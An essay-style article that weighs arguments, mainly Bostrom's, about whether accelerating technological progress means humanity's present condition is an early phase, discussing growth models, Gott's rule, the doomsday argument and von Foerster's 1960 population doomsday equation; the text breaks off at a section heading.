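# Does accelerating technological progress show that humanity's present condition is not its final one?

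## The two views and the shapes that progress can take

Some people who write about humanity's long-term future think that human life today is one stage among several and that the larger changes lie ahead. Others think humanity will remain in roughly its present condition. Much of their disagreement is about how fast technology develops and what anyone can infer from that speed.

Transhumanists want to use technology to end ageing and to enhance human bodies and minds. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote that they start from the premise that the human species in its current form is not the end of its development "but rather a comparatively early phase". Close to a hundred people contributed to the FAQ. A later edition, Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, keeps the premise and the arguments from rates of progress almost word for word.

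The developmental view holds that humanity's present condition is a stage and that fundamental change is still to come. The end-state view holds that humanity will stay in its present condition or one close to it. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, a survey of long-run scenarios, grants that what counts as fundamental is open to argument. He lists some questions that qualify by almost any standard, such as whether machine intelligence will surpass biological intelligence, whether population will explode and whether technology will remake human biology. Here, "transformation" means a change in a feature of that kind, which excludes improvements such as a faster train.

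The two views do not cover every possible future. If humanity died out next century, its present condition would not have lasted, but it would not have been an early phase of a longer development. Much the same holds for a civilisation that repeatedly collapses and recovers, another of Bostrom's scenarios. So an argument against the end-state view is not necessarily an argument for the developmental one.

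### Who has held each view

In *Visions of the Future* (1996), which Bostrom summarises, the economist Robert Heilbroner divided the history of expectations about the future into three phases. In his account, through all of prehistory and most of recorded history, people with very few exceptions expected a worldly future with the same technology and economy. From about 1700 until the middle of the twentieth century or a little later, people in the industrialised world came to believe that science could control the forces of nature, and they looked forward to the results. Since then they have been more ambivalent, expecting disruption and danger as well as benefits. The dates are approximate, and *Peeping over the parapets* (1996), a review of the book in Times Higher Education, puts the start of the hopeful phase around 1750 and its end anywhere between 1945 and 1989.

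For a long time, people held an end-state view by default because they assumed that little would change. Bostrom attributes this to technology developing too slowly for anyone to notice. Detecting the change would have required comparing capabilities across great spans of time, and nobody had the detailed histories or dated excavations to do that. People saw no progress, so they expected none. Inferring the future from the rate of progress in this way was reasonable given their evidence, but the conclusion turned out to be wrong.

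The sociologist Robert Nisbet, in *The Idea of Progress*, gives some reason to doubt that the expectation was so uniform. He cites ancient writers who thought that knowledge had advanced and would keep advancing. Lucretius, in the first century BC, described how people who had lived naked and without shelter slowly developed ships, medicine and the sciences. He added that the human race was still in its infancy, with greater wonders to come, which is very nearly the premise of the FAQ. Seneca expected later generations to be astonished at his contemporaries' ignorance. But both accounts can be largely right, because Nisbet's writers were mostly philosophers and poets writing largely about knowledge and the arts, whereas Heilbroner was describing what whole societies expected for the material lives of ordinary people.

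Faith in progress spread much more widely in the Enlightenment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* cites Turgot and Condorcet in eighteenth-century France, who expected scientific discovery and political freedom to reinforce each other and to improve humanity over the long run, even with setbacks. It also says that Hegel ended his history of freedom in his own time and place, with the constitutional monarchy of Prussia. More recently, Francis Fukuyama argued in *The End of History and the Last Man* that liberal democracy is the final form of human government. Hegel's and Fukuyama's claims about an end state cover only political order. As Bostrom points out, someone can accept Fukuyama's thesis and still expect the general condition of intelligent life on Earth to change beyond recognition.

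### Not final, far from final, soon

The phrase "comparatively early phase" combines two claims that need separate support. The first is that the present condition is not final, meaning that some further lasting change will come. The second is that it is far from final, meaning that much change is still ahead, however many years it takes. Writers who argue from the speed of progress usually add that transformation will come soon. In the FAQ, Bostrom reported that the vast majority of transhumanists expected superintelligence (minds far beyond human ability) and molecular nanotechnology (manufacture to atomic precision) in less than a hundred years.

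Humanity's present condition may not be its final one, yet the final one could differ from it only slightly. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom draws a trajectory on which technological capability rises well above today's level and then levels off for good, below the point at which the human condition would change fundamentally. People in such a world might have better medicine and cheaper energy but still age, die and do their own thinking much as people do now. Bostrom considers this unlikely, for reasons he gives in his case against a plateau, but the scenario is coherent.

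A distant end also does not imply an early transformation. Another of Bostrom's curves shows gradual growth that carries humanity, perhaps over ten thousand years, into what he calls a posthuman condition, one that technology or economic development has changed radically. He also distinguishes how sudden a change is from how soon it comes. Believers in a technological singularity, a burst of development so rapid that it transforms the world almost at once, usually expect it within decades, but a sudden change could also be millennia away.

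Bostrom sensibly concedes in the FAQ that people can often give good grounds for thinking a technology will eventually arrive, but can usually only make informed guesses about when. The moon landing came sooner than most had expected, and fusion power had still not arrived after half a century of anticipation.

### Two meanings of fast

"Fast progress" can mean a high rate of progress, which is the amount gained in a year, or a high growth rate, which is the percentage gained in a year. Something that goes from 100 to 110 in a year has a rate of progress of 10 and a growth rate of 10 per cent. If decades later it goes from 1,000 to 1,050 in a year, its rate of progress is five times what it was, but its growth rate has halved. An observer who then says that progress has never been faster and another who says that growth is slowing are both correct.

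In the FAQ, Bostrom first conjectures that the next fifty years will bring at least as much change as the last fifty, assuming that progress continues in the gradual way it has since the seventeenth century. This requires only a steady amount of change per year. A page later he argues from a steady percentage, citing the historian of science Derek de Solla Price's finding that science and technology, by many indicators, have doubled about every 15 years since the late nineteenth century. A quantity that doubles every 15 years grows about tenfold in fifty years, so the next fifty years would bring ten times as much change as the last fifty. The two arguments are compatible because Bostrom's conjecture includes the words "at least", but evidence for the first, more modest argument gives little support to the second.

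### Four shapes of growth

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviews the mathematical forms that writers have given to technological growth. A single equation covers a good part of them. Let X be the level of technology, or of whatever someone measures, and let X′ be its rate of progress. Then

X′ = gX^φ

where g is a constant and the exponent φ fixes how strongly the existing level feeds back into further progress. Dividing both sides by X gives the growth rate, gX^(φ−1).

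When φ = 0, there is no feedback and growth is linear. X rises by the same amount each year, so its growth rate falls. When φ = 1, growth is exponential. The growth rate stays at g, so the doubling time is constant. When φ is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic. The growth rate rises with X, and the formula gives an infinite X at a finite date. Logistic growth needs a different equation, X′ = r(K − X)X, where r is a constant and K is a ceiling. The curve is close to an exponential while X is small. As X nears K, (K − X) shrinks towards zero and progress stops.

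Each series below starts at 100 and initially grows by 10 a year. The hyperbolic series uses φ = 2, and the logistic series has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year (t) | Linear: 100 + 10t | Exponential: 100e^(0.1t) | Hyperbolic: 100/(1 − 0.1t) | Logistic: 1,000/(1 + 9e^(−t/9)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 130 | 135 | 143 | 134 |
| 6 | 160 | 182 | 250 | 178 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 | 232 |
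| 20 | 300 | 739 | no value | 506 |
| 60 | 700 | 40,343 | no value | 989 |

After three years the four are hard to tell apart. After sixty they describe different worlds.

A quantity that grows linearly passes any fixed level given enough time, even though its growth rate keeps falling. In the table, the rate has fallen to 1.4 per cent by year 60. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence rises along a straight line, a + bt, while human intelligence stays constant. Observers notice little while the machines are well below the human range. Because that range is narrow, the line crosses it quickly, and the change seems abrupt although nothing has accelerated.

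Exponential growth can also continue forever mathematically, but not physically if it consumes matter or space. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume that a civilisation can reach in time t grows at most in proportion to t³, which any exponential growth eventually exceeds. Growth in resources must therefore slow eventually, though perhaps not for a very long time.

Hyperbolic growth is unusual because its formula stops working after a finite time. In the table, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the one after that 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, a set of short derivations named for the writer Vernor Vinge, shows that simple assumptions can produce such growth. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to the world's knowledge, total computing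 power grows as the square of knowledge. If computers then produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. If total power were only proportional to knowledge, growth would be exponential.

Few people, if any, think that such an infinity could really occur. Some economists go further and exclude the equations that lead to one. They require that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never start from zero at a finite past date, and only φ = 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg objects that a simplified model can fit the present well without holding for all time. He takes the infinity as a sign that an abrupt change of regime will come before the predicted date. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the new regime would be a transformation, a slowdown, or a collapse.

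The logistic curve is the only one of the four with a final level, K, and it shows the difference between the two meanings of "fast". In the table, the rate of progress rises for almost twenty years, from 10 a year to nearly 28, while the growth rate falls from the start. Whether a ceiling favours the end-state view depends on how far below K the present lies. Sandberg describes one reading in which K is everything there is to know, and humanity is moving from no technology to the most advanced technology possible in a very short time by historical standards. Early data seldom show where K is, which is a problem for Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

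### What an inference from a past rate needs

None of these formulas by itself yields a conclusion about humanity. The trend also has to continue, there has to be room left above the present level, and the measured quantity has to bear on the human condition.

Steady progress so far does not guarantee that progress will continue. In the FAQ, Bostrom held that only "an abrupt reversal of current trends" could keep the changes that many transhumanists foresee from arriving within the twenty-first century. The logistic series is a counterexample in principle, since it fades smoothly without ever reversing. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom rejects the older idea that history moves in cycles as an account of the actual world, but he notes that someone living in the rising part of a cycle would also see a long stretch of steady development.

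The claim that the present is far from final depends most on how much room for improvement remains, which the speed of past progress cannot establish. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, includes the observation that electric motors, pumps and power transmission often run at around 90 per cent efficiency already. A motor at 90 per cent can deliver at most about 11 per cent more work from the same energy, however quickly engineers improved it in the past. A commenter there called the examples cherry-picked, and for technology as a whole the objection has force. For information storage, for instance, Sandberg cites a physical limit on the order of 10^43 bits for a system of one kilogram and one metre. In both cases, the estimate of remaining room comes from physics and engineering, not from past rates of improvement. In the FAQ,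 Bostrom likewise recommended analysis of physical and engineering constraints as a better guide than lists of past predictions, and brought in trend lines only afterwards, as another way of forming a view.

The amount of progress can differ enormously depending on which quantity is measured. In the FAQ, computer performance doubles every 18 months, which multiplies it by about ten billion over fifty years. Price's indicators double every 15 years and so grow about tenfold in the same period. The world economy, which according to Bostrom has doubled roughly every 20 years, grows less than sixfold. He suggests that economic growth may be the better index of technology as a whole, because it weights each innovation by its economic importance, whereas a list of fast-moving fields reflects its compiler's choices. But economic output doesn't directly measure the human condition, since an economy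 could grow sixfold while people lived no longer than before and still did all the thinking themselves.

Bostrom prefers "technological development" to "progress" because "progress" implies that things get better, which greater capability does not guarantee. He thinks the gravest threats to human survival this century come from technologies not yet developed, such as engineered viruses, though some of the same technologies would also help counter those threats. Other critics reject the link between technology and improvement more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, writing in light of the catastrophes of the twentieth century, treated the rise of modern science and technology as regression. The entry on transhumanism in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology objects that the movement bases its picture of a posthuman future on particular,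 racialised forms of life and thought. Someone can accept all these objections to calling the change an advance and still hold the developmental view, because a change for the worse could still transform the human condition.

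## Bostrom's case against the present as a plateau

Bostrom argues most directly against the end-state view in a few pages of *The Future of Humanity* on what he calls plateau scenarios. One of his premises is the speed of technological change, but most of the others would hold even if technology advanced slowly.

He sorts humanity's possible long-run futures into four families. In the extinction scenarios, humanity dies out and leaves no successors. In recurrent collapse, global civilisation keeps falling and recovering within a limited band of development. In a plateau scenario, technological capability stays near today's level, or rises and then levels off for good, while life remains recognisably human. The remaining family, posthumanity, contains the futures in which people or their successors reach a posthuman condition. Bostrom defines this as a condition with at least one of the following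 features:

- a population of more than a trillion persons
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years
- cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum, in a large fraction of the population
- near-complete control over sensory input, for most people most of the time
- psychological suffering that has become rare
- any other change as large or as profound as one of these

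Bostrom's definition of a posthuman condition sets a high bar. Doubling life expectancy from the world average of 67 years that he cites would change a basic feature of human life but still fall far short of 500 years. But the list doesn't require a new kind of human being. World population was about 6.6 billion when he wrote, and at growth of 1 per cent a year, close to the rate at the time, there would be a trillion ordinary people after about 500 years. He admits that the definition is vague and somewhat arbitrary. The last item leaves the most to judgement, and this affects the argument because the more changes count as posthuman, the fewer futures count as plateaus.

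Bostrom thinks recurrent collapse is unlikely to go on forever. Its cause would have to strike every advanced civilisation, including those that foresaw it, without ever killing everyone. Each cycle also carries some chance that civilisation will rise above or fall below the range in which it has been moving. If that chance were 5 per cent per cycle, the pattern would have only about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50 cycles. That leaves extinction, a plateau and posthumanity as lasting outcomes.

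### Why today's level is unlikely to be the last

In a shorter chapter with the same title, Bostrom writes that many people seem to hold a static view without stating it. They expect changes in politics, culture and gadgets, but not in the basic parameters of life. He begins his case against this view by pointing out that it implies humanity has only just reached its final condition, during a period of exceptionally rapid change. He cites the historian of technology Vaclav Smil, who holds that the past six generations brought the most rapid and profound change in 5,000 years of recorded history. On a scale where the Earth formed one year ago, the Industrial Revolution took place less than two seconds ago, and it would be quite a coincidence if humanity's final condition had begun within that time.

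A plateau would also break with long-established trends. Bostrom calculates that if the world economy keeps growing at the pace of the previous half century, it will be seven times larger by 2050 than in 2007, and almost 50 times larger by 2100. These figures seem high, because they require growth of between 4 and 5 per cent a year, whereas his shorter chapter puts average world growth over the preceding three decades at about 3 per cent. His conclusion still holds at 3 per cent, since the economy would be 3.6 times larger by 2050 and about 16 times larger by 2100.

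The trend does not produce a posthuman condition. Bostrom reports that world output per person rose by about 860 per cent over the twentieth century, but that growth brought about none of the first five features on his list. Another rise of that size would show only that humanity's condition is not literally standing still.

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) notes that a "status quo" future could mean that the state of civilisation persists, that its trends persist, or even that the trends in its trends do. Over long periods, these lead to different futures. If the economy keeps growing as it does now, life in a thousand years will probably look very different from life today, so growth would have to stop for life to stay the same. The paper concludes that status quo trajectories are unlikely to last into the distant future, partly for astronomical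 reasons that concern far longer timescales than anything in Bostrom's argument.

The static view also requires that several foreseeable technologies never arrive, or never matter. Bostrom's examples include virtual reality, pervasive surveillance, drugs that let people adjust their personality, control over the brain circuits behind well-being, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. The control of ageing is the clearest example. A person who kept the yearly risk of death of a 20-year-old would have a life expectancy of about a thousand years, so this technology, if widely used, would produce a posthuman condition by itself.

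Bostrom asks people who doubt these developments whether they doubt that the technologies are feasible at all, or only that they will come soon. He asks whether they would still say never if the period were 200 years, or 10,000. The question is useful because much everyday scepticism about such technologies is about timing, and a late arrival would not support the view that the present is an end state. It is less effective against someone who doubts feasibility. Virtual reality and surveillance extend things that already existed in 2009, but would not obviously transform the human condition. Control of ageing would transform it, but nobody had shown that it could be done.

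None of this conflicts with Fukuyama's thesis about the final form of government. But Bostrom notes that Fukuyama later linked politics to biology, warning in *Our Posthuman Future* that using technology to modify human nature directly could undermine the foundations of liberal democracy. If so, the final form of government would depend on humanity's final biological condition.

### A plateau somewhat higher up

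A more cautious defender of the end-state view can accept the argument so far and expect a plateau somewhat above today's level but short of any transformation. This position doesn't require the coincidence that the plateau is happening now, and it allows the economy to be several times larger in 2100. Bostrom therefore asks what could make development stop at that particular level, and he considers three explanations.

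One objection is that the laws of physics rule out anything much better than the present. Bostrom replies that the known laws appear to permit forms of organisation that would count as posthuman, and that he sees no fundamental obstacle to building the technologies they need. This has to be shown for each technology separately, and he refers to other works for the details.

Another explanation is that a posthuman condition is possible but too difficult to reach. Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of difficulty. If getting there takes a great many hard but individually feasible steps, it will take a long time, but humanity can still do it. For this explanation to hold, the difficulty would have to be one that no sequence of feasible steps can overcome. An example would be an enormously complex system that fails if any part is wrong, and that engineers cannot build by trial and error or from separately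 testable parts.

Some writers have claimed that complexity creates barriers to technological progress. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that safety mechanisms added to complex systems often backfire, because they add complexity and new ways for parts to interact badly. Jaron Lanier has argued that software development has run into a barrier of roughly this sort. Bostrom finds these arguments problematic, but his main reply is that even if they were sound, a barrier in software would not stop biotechnology. Barriers would have to block every route to a posthuman condition to keep humanity on a plateau. He also considers a barrier in social organisation, based on Joseph Tainter's theory that societies collapse when added complexity takes more resources than it returns. Bostrom says it is unclear that the required technologies need a much more complex society than the present one.

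The reply that a long sequence of feasible steps can end in success assumes that people will keep taking them. They may stop if each step requires more resources than the last and brings less benefit, so the argument from difficulty becomes partly an argument about whether people will be willing to continue.

Bostrom's remaining explanation is that humanity might stop developing, either by design or because institutions and attitudes happen to block further development. He says unwillingness to continue would have to grow strong enough to overcome a process of innovation that now looks inexorable. The halt would also have to cover every country and underground movement, and last for tens of thousands of years or more. The last requirement is probably the hardest. If a global ban had a one in a thousand chance of lapsing in any year, the odds against its lasting 10,000 years would be about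 22,000 to one.

Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, gives a similar reason for doubting that bans would hold. Hobbyists already experiment with DNA outside professional laboratories. He thinks a moratorium on genetic engineering or nanotechnology would drive more of the work underground rather than end it.

However, Bostrom says a halt could last under a singleton, a world order with a single independent decision-maker at the highest level. In the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing and could eventually invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no outside competitor, and new surveillance technology might protect it against revolt. In *The Future of Humanity*, he also grants that a very stable political system, supported by surveillance and population control, could help a plateau last.

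Bostrom replies that controls strong enough to hold back development forever might change the human condition so much that the result would itself count as posthuman. This is his weakest reply. A world government that policed laboratories, but otherwise left people to live and die at about the ages they do now, would have none of the first five features on his list, so it could qualify only under the catch-all at the end. Enforcing a permanent plateau would require an institution far more durable than any in history, but his argument doesn't rule it out.

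### The Technological Completion Conjecture

These replies rest on a general principle that Bostrom calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. Where the sand lands affects which parts fill first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. Funding decisions can similarly bring one capability forward and delay another, but later advances in instruments and understanding eventually make even the neglected ones easy to develop.

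Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with physical law but so hard to develop that even an indefinitely long effort would never succeed. Or people might continue research in general but never develop some technology that they could, and no other technology would provide the same capability. Someone can also accept the conjecture but think its condition will not be met because research will at some point effectively stop.

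To judge which capabilities are possible, Bostrom relies on what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses established physics and computer simulation to work out the properties of systems that nobody can build yet. He concedes that this method will not always settle whether something is feasible.

The conjecture doesn't specify a rate of progress, so it would apply equally to a civilisation that made one significant invention a century, provided that it never stopped. The part of Bostrom's case that most strongly supports a distant final condition, rather than merely a later one, therefore doesn't depend on the speed of technological progress. It depends on how much physics permits and whether the effort continues.

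The conjecture also sets no timescale, so either a slow ascent over thousands of years or the sudden one that Bostrom calls the singularity hypothesis would satisfy it. For the sudden version, Bostrom cites the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design better ones still. Sceptics reply that people make the easiest improvements first and that each later one takes more intelligence and labour. Bostrom thinks an intelligence explosion would require intelligence to grow faster than the difficulty of improving it, and to keep doing so for long enough.

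Bostrom thinks the possibility is easiest to assess for uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan and simulate it on a powerful computer. If this worked, copying a skilled worker would take minutes or hours. The supply of skilled labour could then grow very quickly without anyone having to create a mind more intelligent than a human's.

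### Is the timing a coincidence?

The speed of progress bears most directly on the premise about timing, which assumes that people are unlikely to be living at a special moment. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned the same assumption into a formula in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

Gott's rule assumes that an observer sees a thing at a random moment in its existence. There is then a 95 per cent chance that this moment falls after the first fortieth of the thing's total duration and before the last fortieth, in which case its future will be between one 39th and 39 times as long as its past. The chance that the future will be at least Y times as long as the past is 1/(1 + Y). Gott applied the rule to *Homo sapiens*, which he took to be 200,000 years old, and predicted that it would last another 5,100 to 7.8 million years.

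If the industrial era began around 1760, it was 266 years old in 2026. Dividing and multiplying that age by 39 gives limits of about 7 and 10,400 more years. The rule gives the era a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 266 years and a 21 per cent chance of lasting another thousand. The chance that it ends within seven years is only about 2.5 per cent, so Bostrom's premise looks sound. But the chance that it ends before 2100 is 22 per cent. If fast change gave way to a plateau around then, people alive today would not be in a particularly unusual position. The timing premise therefore counts against a plateau at today's level, but hardly at all against one slightly higher.

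The limits also depend on when the relevant period of rapid change started, which the rule does not determine. If it started in 1945, they become about 2 and 3,200 years.

Gott's rule has a reasonable record on some samples. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott reports checking how much longer the 313 world leaders in power on the day his earlier article appeared stayed in office. Of the 312 cases decided by 2003, 295 fell within the 95 per cent limits, assuming that no remaining leader would serve past the age of 100.

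The physicist Carlton Caves thinks such tests miss the point. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that the rule is correct, and trivial, for something whose age is unknown, since half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives. Once the age is known, the prediction depends on how long such things usually last. Let Π(t) be the probability, judged beforehand, that a thing of this kind survives at least to age t. For a thing of age t, the chance of a future at least Y times as long as its past is

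Π((1 + Y)t) / Π(t)

This equals Gott's 1/(1 + Y) if Π(t) is proportional to 1/t, which means the thing has no characteristic lifespan. People do have one, so the rule gives a 60-year-old an absurd 50 per cent chance of reaching 120.

Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of reaching twice its age. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008. He answered that the rule applies to a random dog or a whole sample, not to the oldest dogs in a sample, which are special by definition. He also agreed that lifespan data give narrower predictions where they exist, but nobody has such data for other intelligent species.

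Nobody has data on how long other industrial eras lasted, which gives Gott's rule some claim to be a starting point here. But Caves restricts the rule to things with no identifiable timescales, and an industrial era has several candidates, such as the time needed to exhaust a fuel or the time before a growing economy meets a physical limit. Where such information is available, it should replace the rule. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, add that Gott has no right to assume that humanity will not last forever. Gott's reply to this kind of objection is that if something lasted forever, nearly all its observers would live in the extremely distant future, so today's observers would be very special.

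### Growth as a sign of lateness

The same style of reasoning can make rapid growth a bad sign for humanity's future. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the doomsday argument, which is based on numbers of people instead of years. As an analogy, one urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin and draws number 7. That draw has a one in ten chance from the small urn and a one in a thousand chance from the large one, so the odds are now 100 to 1 that the ball came from the small urn.

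The balls now stand for human beings, numbered in order of birth. On the figure Bostrom uses, about 60 billion people have lived so far. A birth number near 60 billion is 100 times as likely if 120 billion people will ever live as it is if 12 trillion will. Someone who first thought the two totals equally probable should therefore end up about 99 per cent confident of the smaller one.

Growth adds to the effect. Suppose a population starts with one person and doubles each period until a sudden end. After ten periods, 1,023 people have lived, 512 of them in the last period and 896 in the last three. However many periods there are, slightly more than half of all people live in the last one. Someone who knows only that they live somewhere in this history should therefore assign about a 50% chance to being in the final period. In Bostrom's argument, an end during rapid growth would be a strange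 coincidence, but in this model most people who ever live experience such an end.

Humanity's population has grown less steeply than the model's. The 6.6 billion people alive in 2007 were about 11 per cent of the 60 billion, not half. The result also depends on the end being sudden. If the population in the example instead stayed at 512 for another hundred periods, 98 per cent of all people would live on that plateau, and the people in the growth phase would be unusual. The doomsday argument therefore doesn't support the expectation of a long and stable end state, because it counts against every future with a great many people in it. It counts even more strongly against a posthuman civilisation of a trillion, and Gott's *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* does conclude that humanity is unlikely to colonise the Galaxy.

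The best-known reply is the self-indication assumption, which holds that a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. In the example, the total of 12 trillion contains 100 times as many people as the total of 120 billion, so under this assumption it starts with 100 times the weight. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) notes that this exactly cancels the factor of 100 from the birth number. It adds that Bostrom rejects the assumption but still does not accept the doomsday conclusion. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* examines several arguments for the assumption and finds them flawed or inconclusive.

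The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a simpler reply, that people know much more about their situation than their birth number. If a population of bacteria has doubled every hour for days, another doubling in the next hour is a better guess than a halving. Human population growth, taken alone, likewise favours futures with many more people. Schwarz grants that there is plenty of other evidence, including reasons to expect population growth to end soon, and that it is hard to know how to weigh it all together. As with Gott's rule, such specific evidence should replace a general presumption about typical observers.

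Bostrom's premise about timing can be defended without assuming that we are typical observers. If a permanent levelling-off could begin at any time in the next several thousand years, it is unlikely to have begun just now. But this reasoning depends on spreading the possible dates over a long future, which someone who expects a ceiling soon would not accept.

### Capability, improvement and catastrophe

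Even if the Technological Completion Conjecture is true, it does not by itself show that humanity will reach a posthuman condition, because it is about capabilities rather than how people live. Bostrom acknowledges that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. Several items on his list require use on a very large scale. If a few thousand people lived for a thousand years and everyone else declined the treatment, average life expectancy would barely change. A defender of the developmental view therefore also needs to explain why people would adopt these technologies widely.

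Verdoux disputes a different step, the assumption that technological development has made life better. He argues that transhumanists count the problems that technology solves and overlook the ones it creates. If engineers build defensive nanobots against runaway self-replicating ones, they restore roughly the safety that people had before either existed. He also objects to the usual comparison of the present with life a few centuries ago, which Kurzweil makes. The anthropologist Mark Cohen argues that Europe's urban populations of the fourteenth to eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst nourished and shortest-lived in history. On Cohen's account, health declined after people adopted farming and, for most people, did not clearly recover until the nineteenth or twentieth century.

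Like the other objections to the word "progress", this one does little to weaken the argument against a plateau, which requires only that capabilities accumulate. If anything, the adoption of farming supports the argument, since it is a historical case of a transformation that made many lives worse.

Verdoux's argument about risk is more threatening, because humanity may not survive long enough to reach either a plateau or a posthuman condition. He counts 23 categories of existential risk in Bostrom's work, compared with one or two before 1945, and suggests that if dangerous technologies develop exponentially, the risks will too. The count is weak evidence, since it depends on how the risks are grouped, and four of the categories are "something unforeseen". Exponential growth in a technology also doesn't imply exponential growth in its dangers, particularly when defences improve at the same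 time.

The direct estimates are still high. Bostrom cites Leslie's 30 per cent chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees's view that humanity has no better than an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. *The Future of Humanity* gives no time limit for that figure, but his shorter chapter applies it to this century, which is a much stronger claim. These estimates are personal judgements, and Leslie's rests partly on the doomsday argument. Bostrom adds that people who think the danger is severe may be more likely to write books about it.

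In a paper on existential risks, Bostrom writes that accelerating technology may be bringing humanity to a critical phase that decides whether it has a future. Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, describes a similar view of Carl Sagan's, who called the present "the time of perils" because, for the first time, a species on Earth can destroy itself and can also protect its future by spreading to other planets. On this view, the present is a special moment, and the speed of progress is evidence that something large will happen, but not of what it will be.

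Verdoux nevertheless endorses the transhumanist programme. He expects it to make self-annihilation more likely, but thinks the alternatives, from selective bans to a return to hunting and gathering, would make it more likely still.

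## Growth that speeds up: world population and world output

World population appeared to follow a hyperbola for about two thousand years. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, so if growth followed one, it would be easy to calculate when a transformation must come. In 1960, three researchers in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

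### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the simplest equation for a population,

N′ = aN

where N is the number of people and a is births minus deaths per person per year. If a stays constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that a falls as a population grows, because its members compete for food and space, and this gives a logistic curve. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes do level off in roughly this way.

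The paper proposed that people are different because they can communicate. Creatures that communicate poorly are mostly rivals, so each additional one makes life harder for the rest. People can form coalitions, and a larger coalition may be better at protecting its members from hazards and improving how they live. In the extreme case, humanity would act like a single player in a game against nature. On this hypothesis a rises with N. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote it as a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants, which turns the equation into

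N′ = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year, K is another constant, and t₀ is the year in which N becomes infinite.

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, left out any that seemed to repeat another, and found that the best-fitting constants were t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. In the general equation X′ = gX^φ, a k of 0.990 makes φ about 2.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people alive.

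The margin of error on t₀ ran from 2021 to 2032, so naming a day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. But von Foerster and colleagues presented the approximate date as robust in the 1960 paper. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence available in his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the extrapolation extended only about 4 per cent beyond the period the data covered. They concluded that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, and that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

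They did not expect this to happen. TIME reported that von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to the need for birth control. The paper calls for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by reducing the average family to slightly more than two children.

The table compares the formula with later estimates. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) lists the estimates up to 1990, and Yakovenko gives the one for 2023. The 2020 figure is the commonly cited round number.

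| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 |

For thirty years after the paper appeared, there were more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in his *Papers on World Population*). He was right about the number of people, but the growth rate was already falling. It peaked at 2.0 per cent a year in the 1960s and was down to 1.8 per cent in the 1980s, whereas under the formula it should have risen from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. Population did not fall behind the formula until the 1990s, so anyone who checked only the total would have noticed the change about two decades late.

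The formula also had to fail for biological reasons. One year before the final date, it gives a population of 179 billion that would double in the next six months, less time than a pregnancy takes. It had to fail much earlier than that, because from 2002 onwards it gives growth of more than 4 per cent a year, which would require very large families almost everywhere. The formula also fails when applied to the distant past. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated, for fun, that it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

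### More people, more ideas

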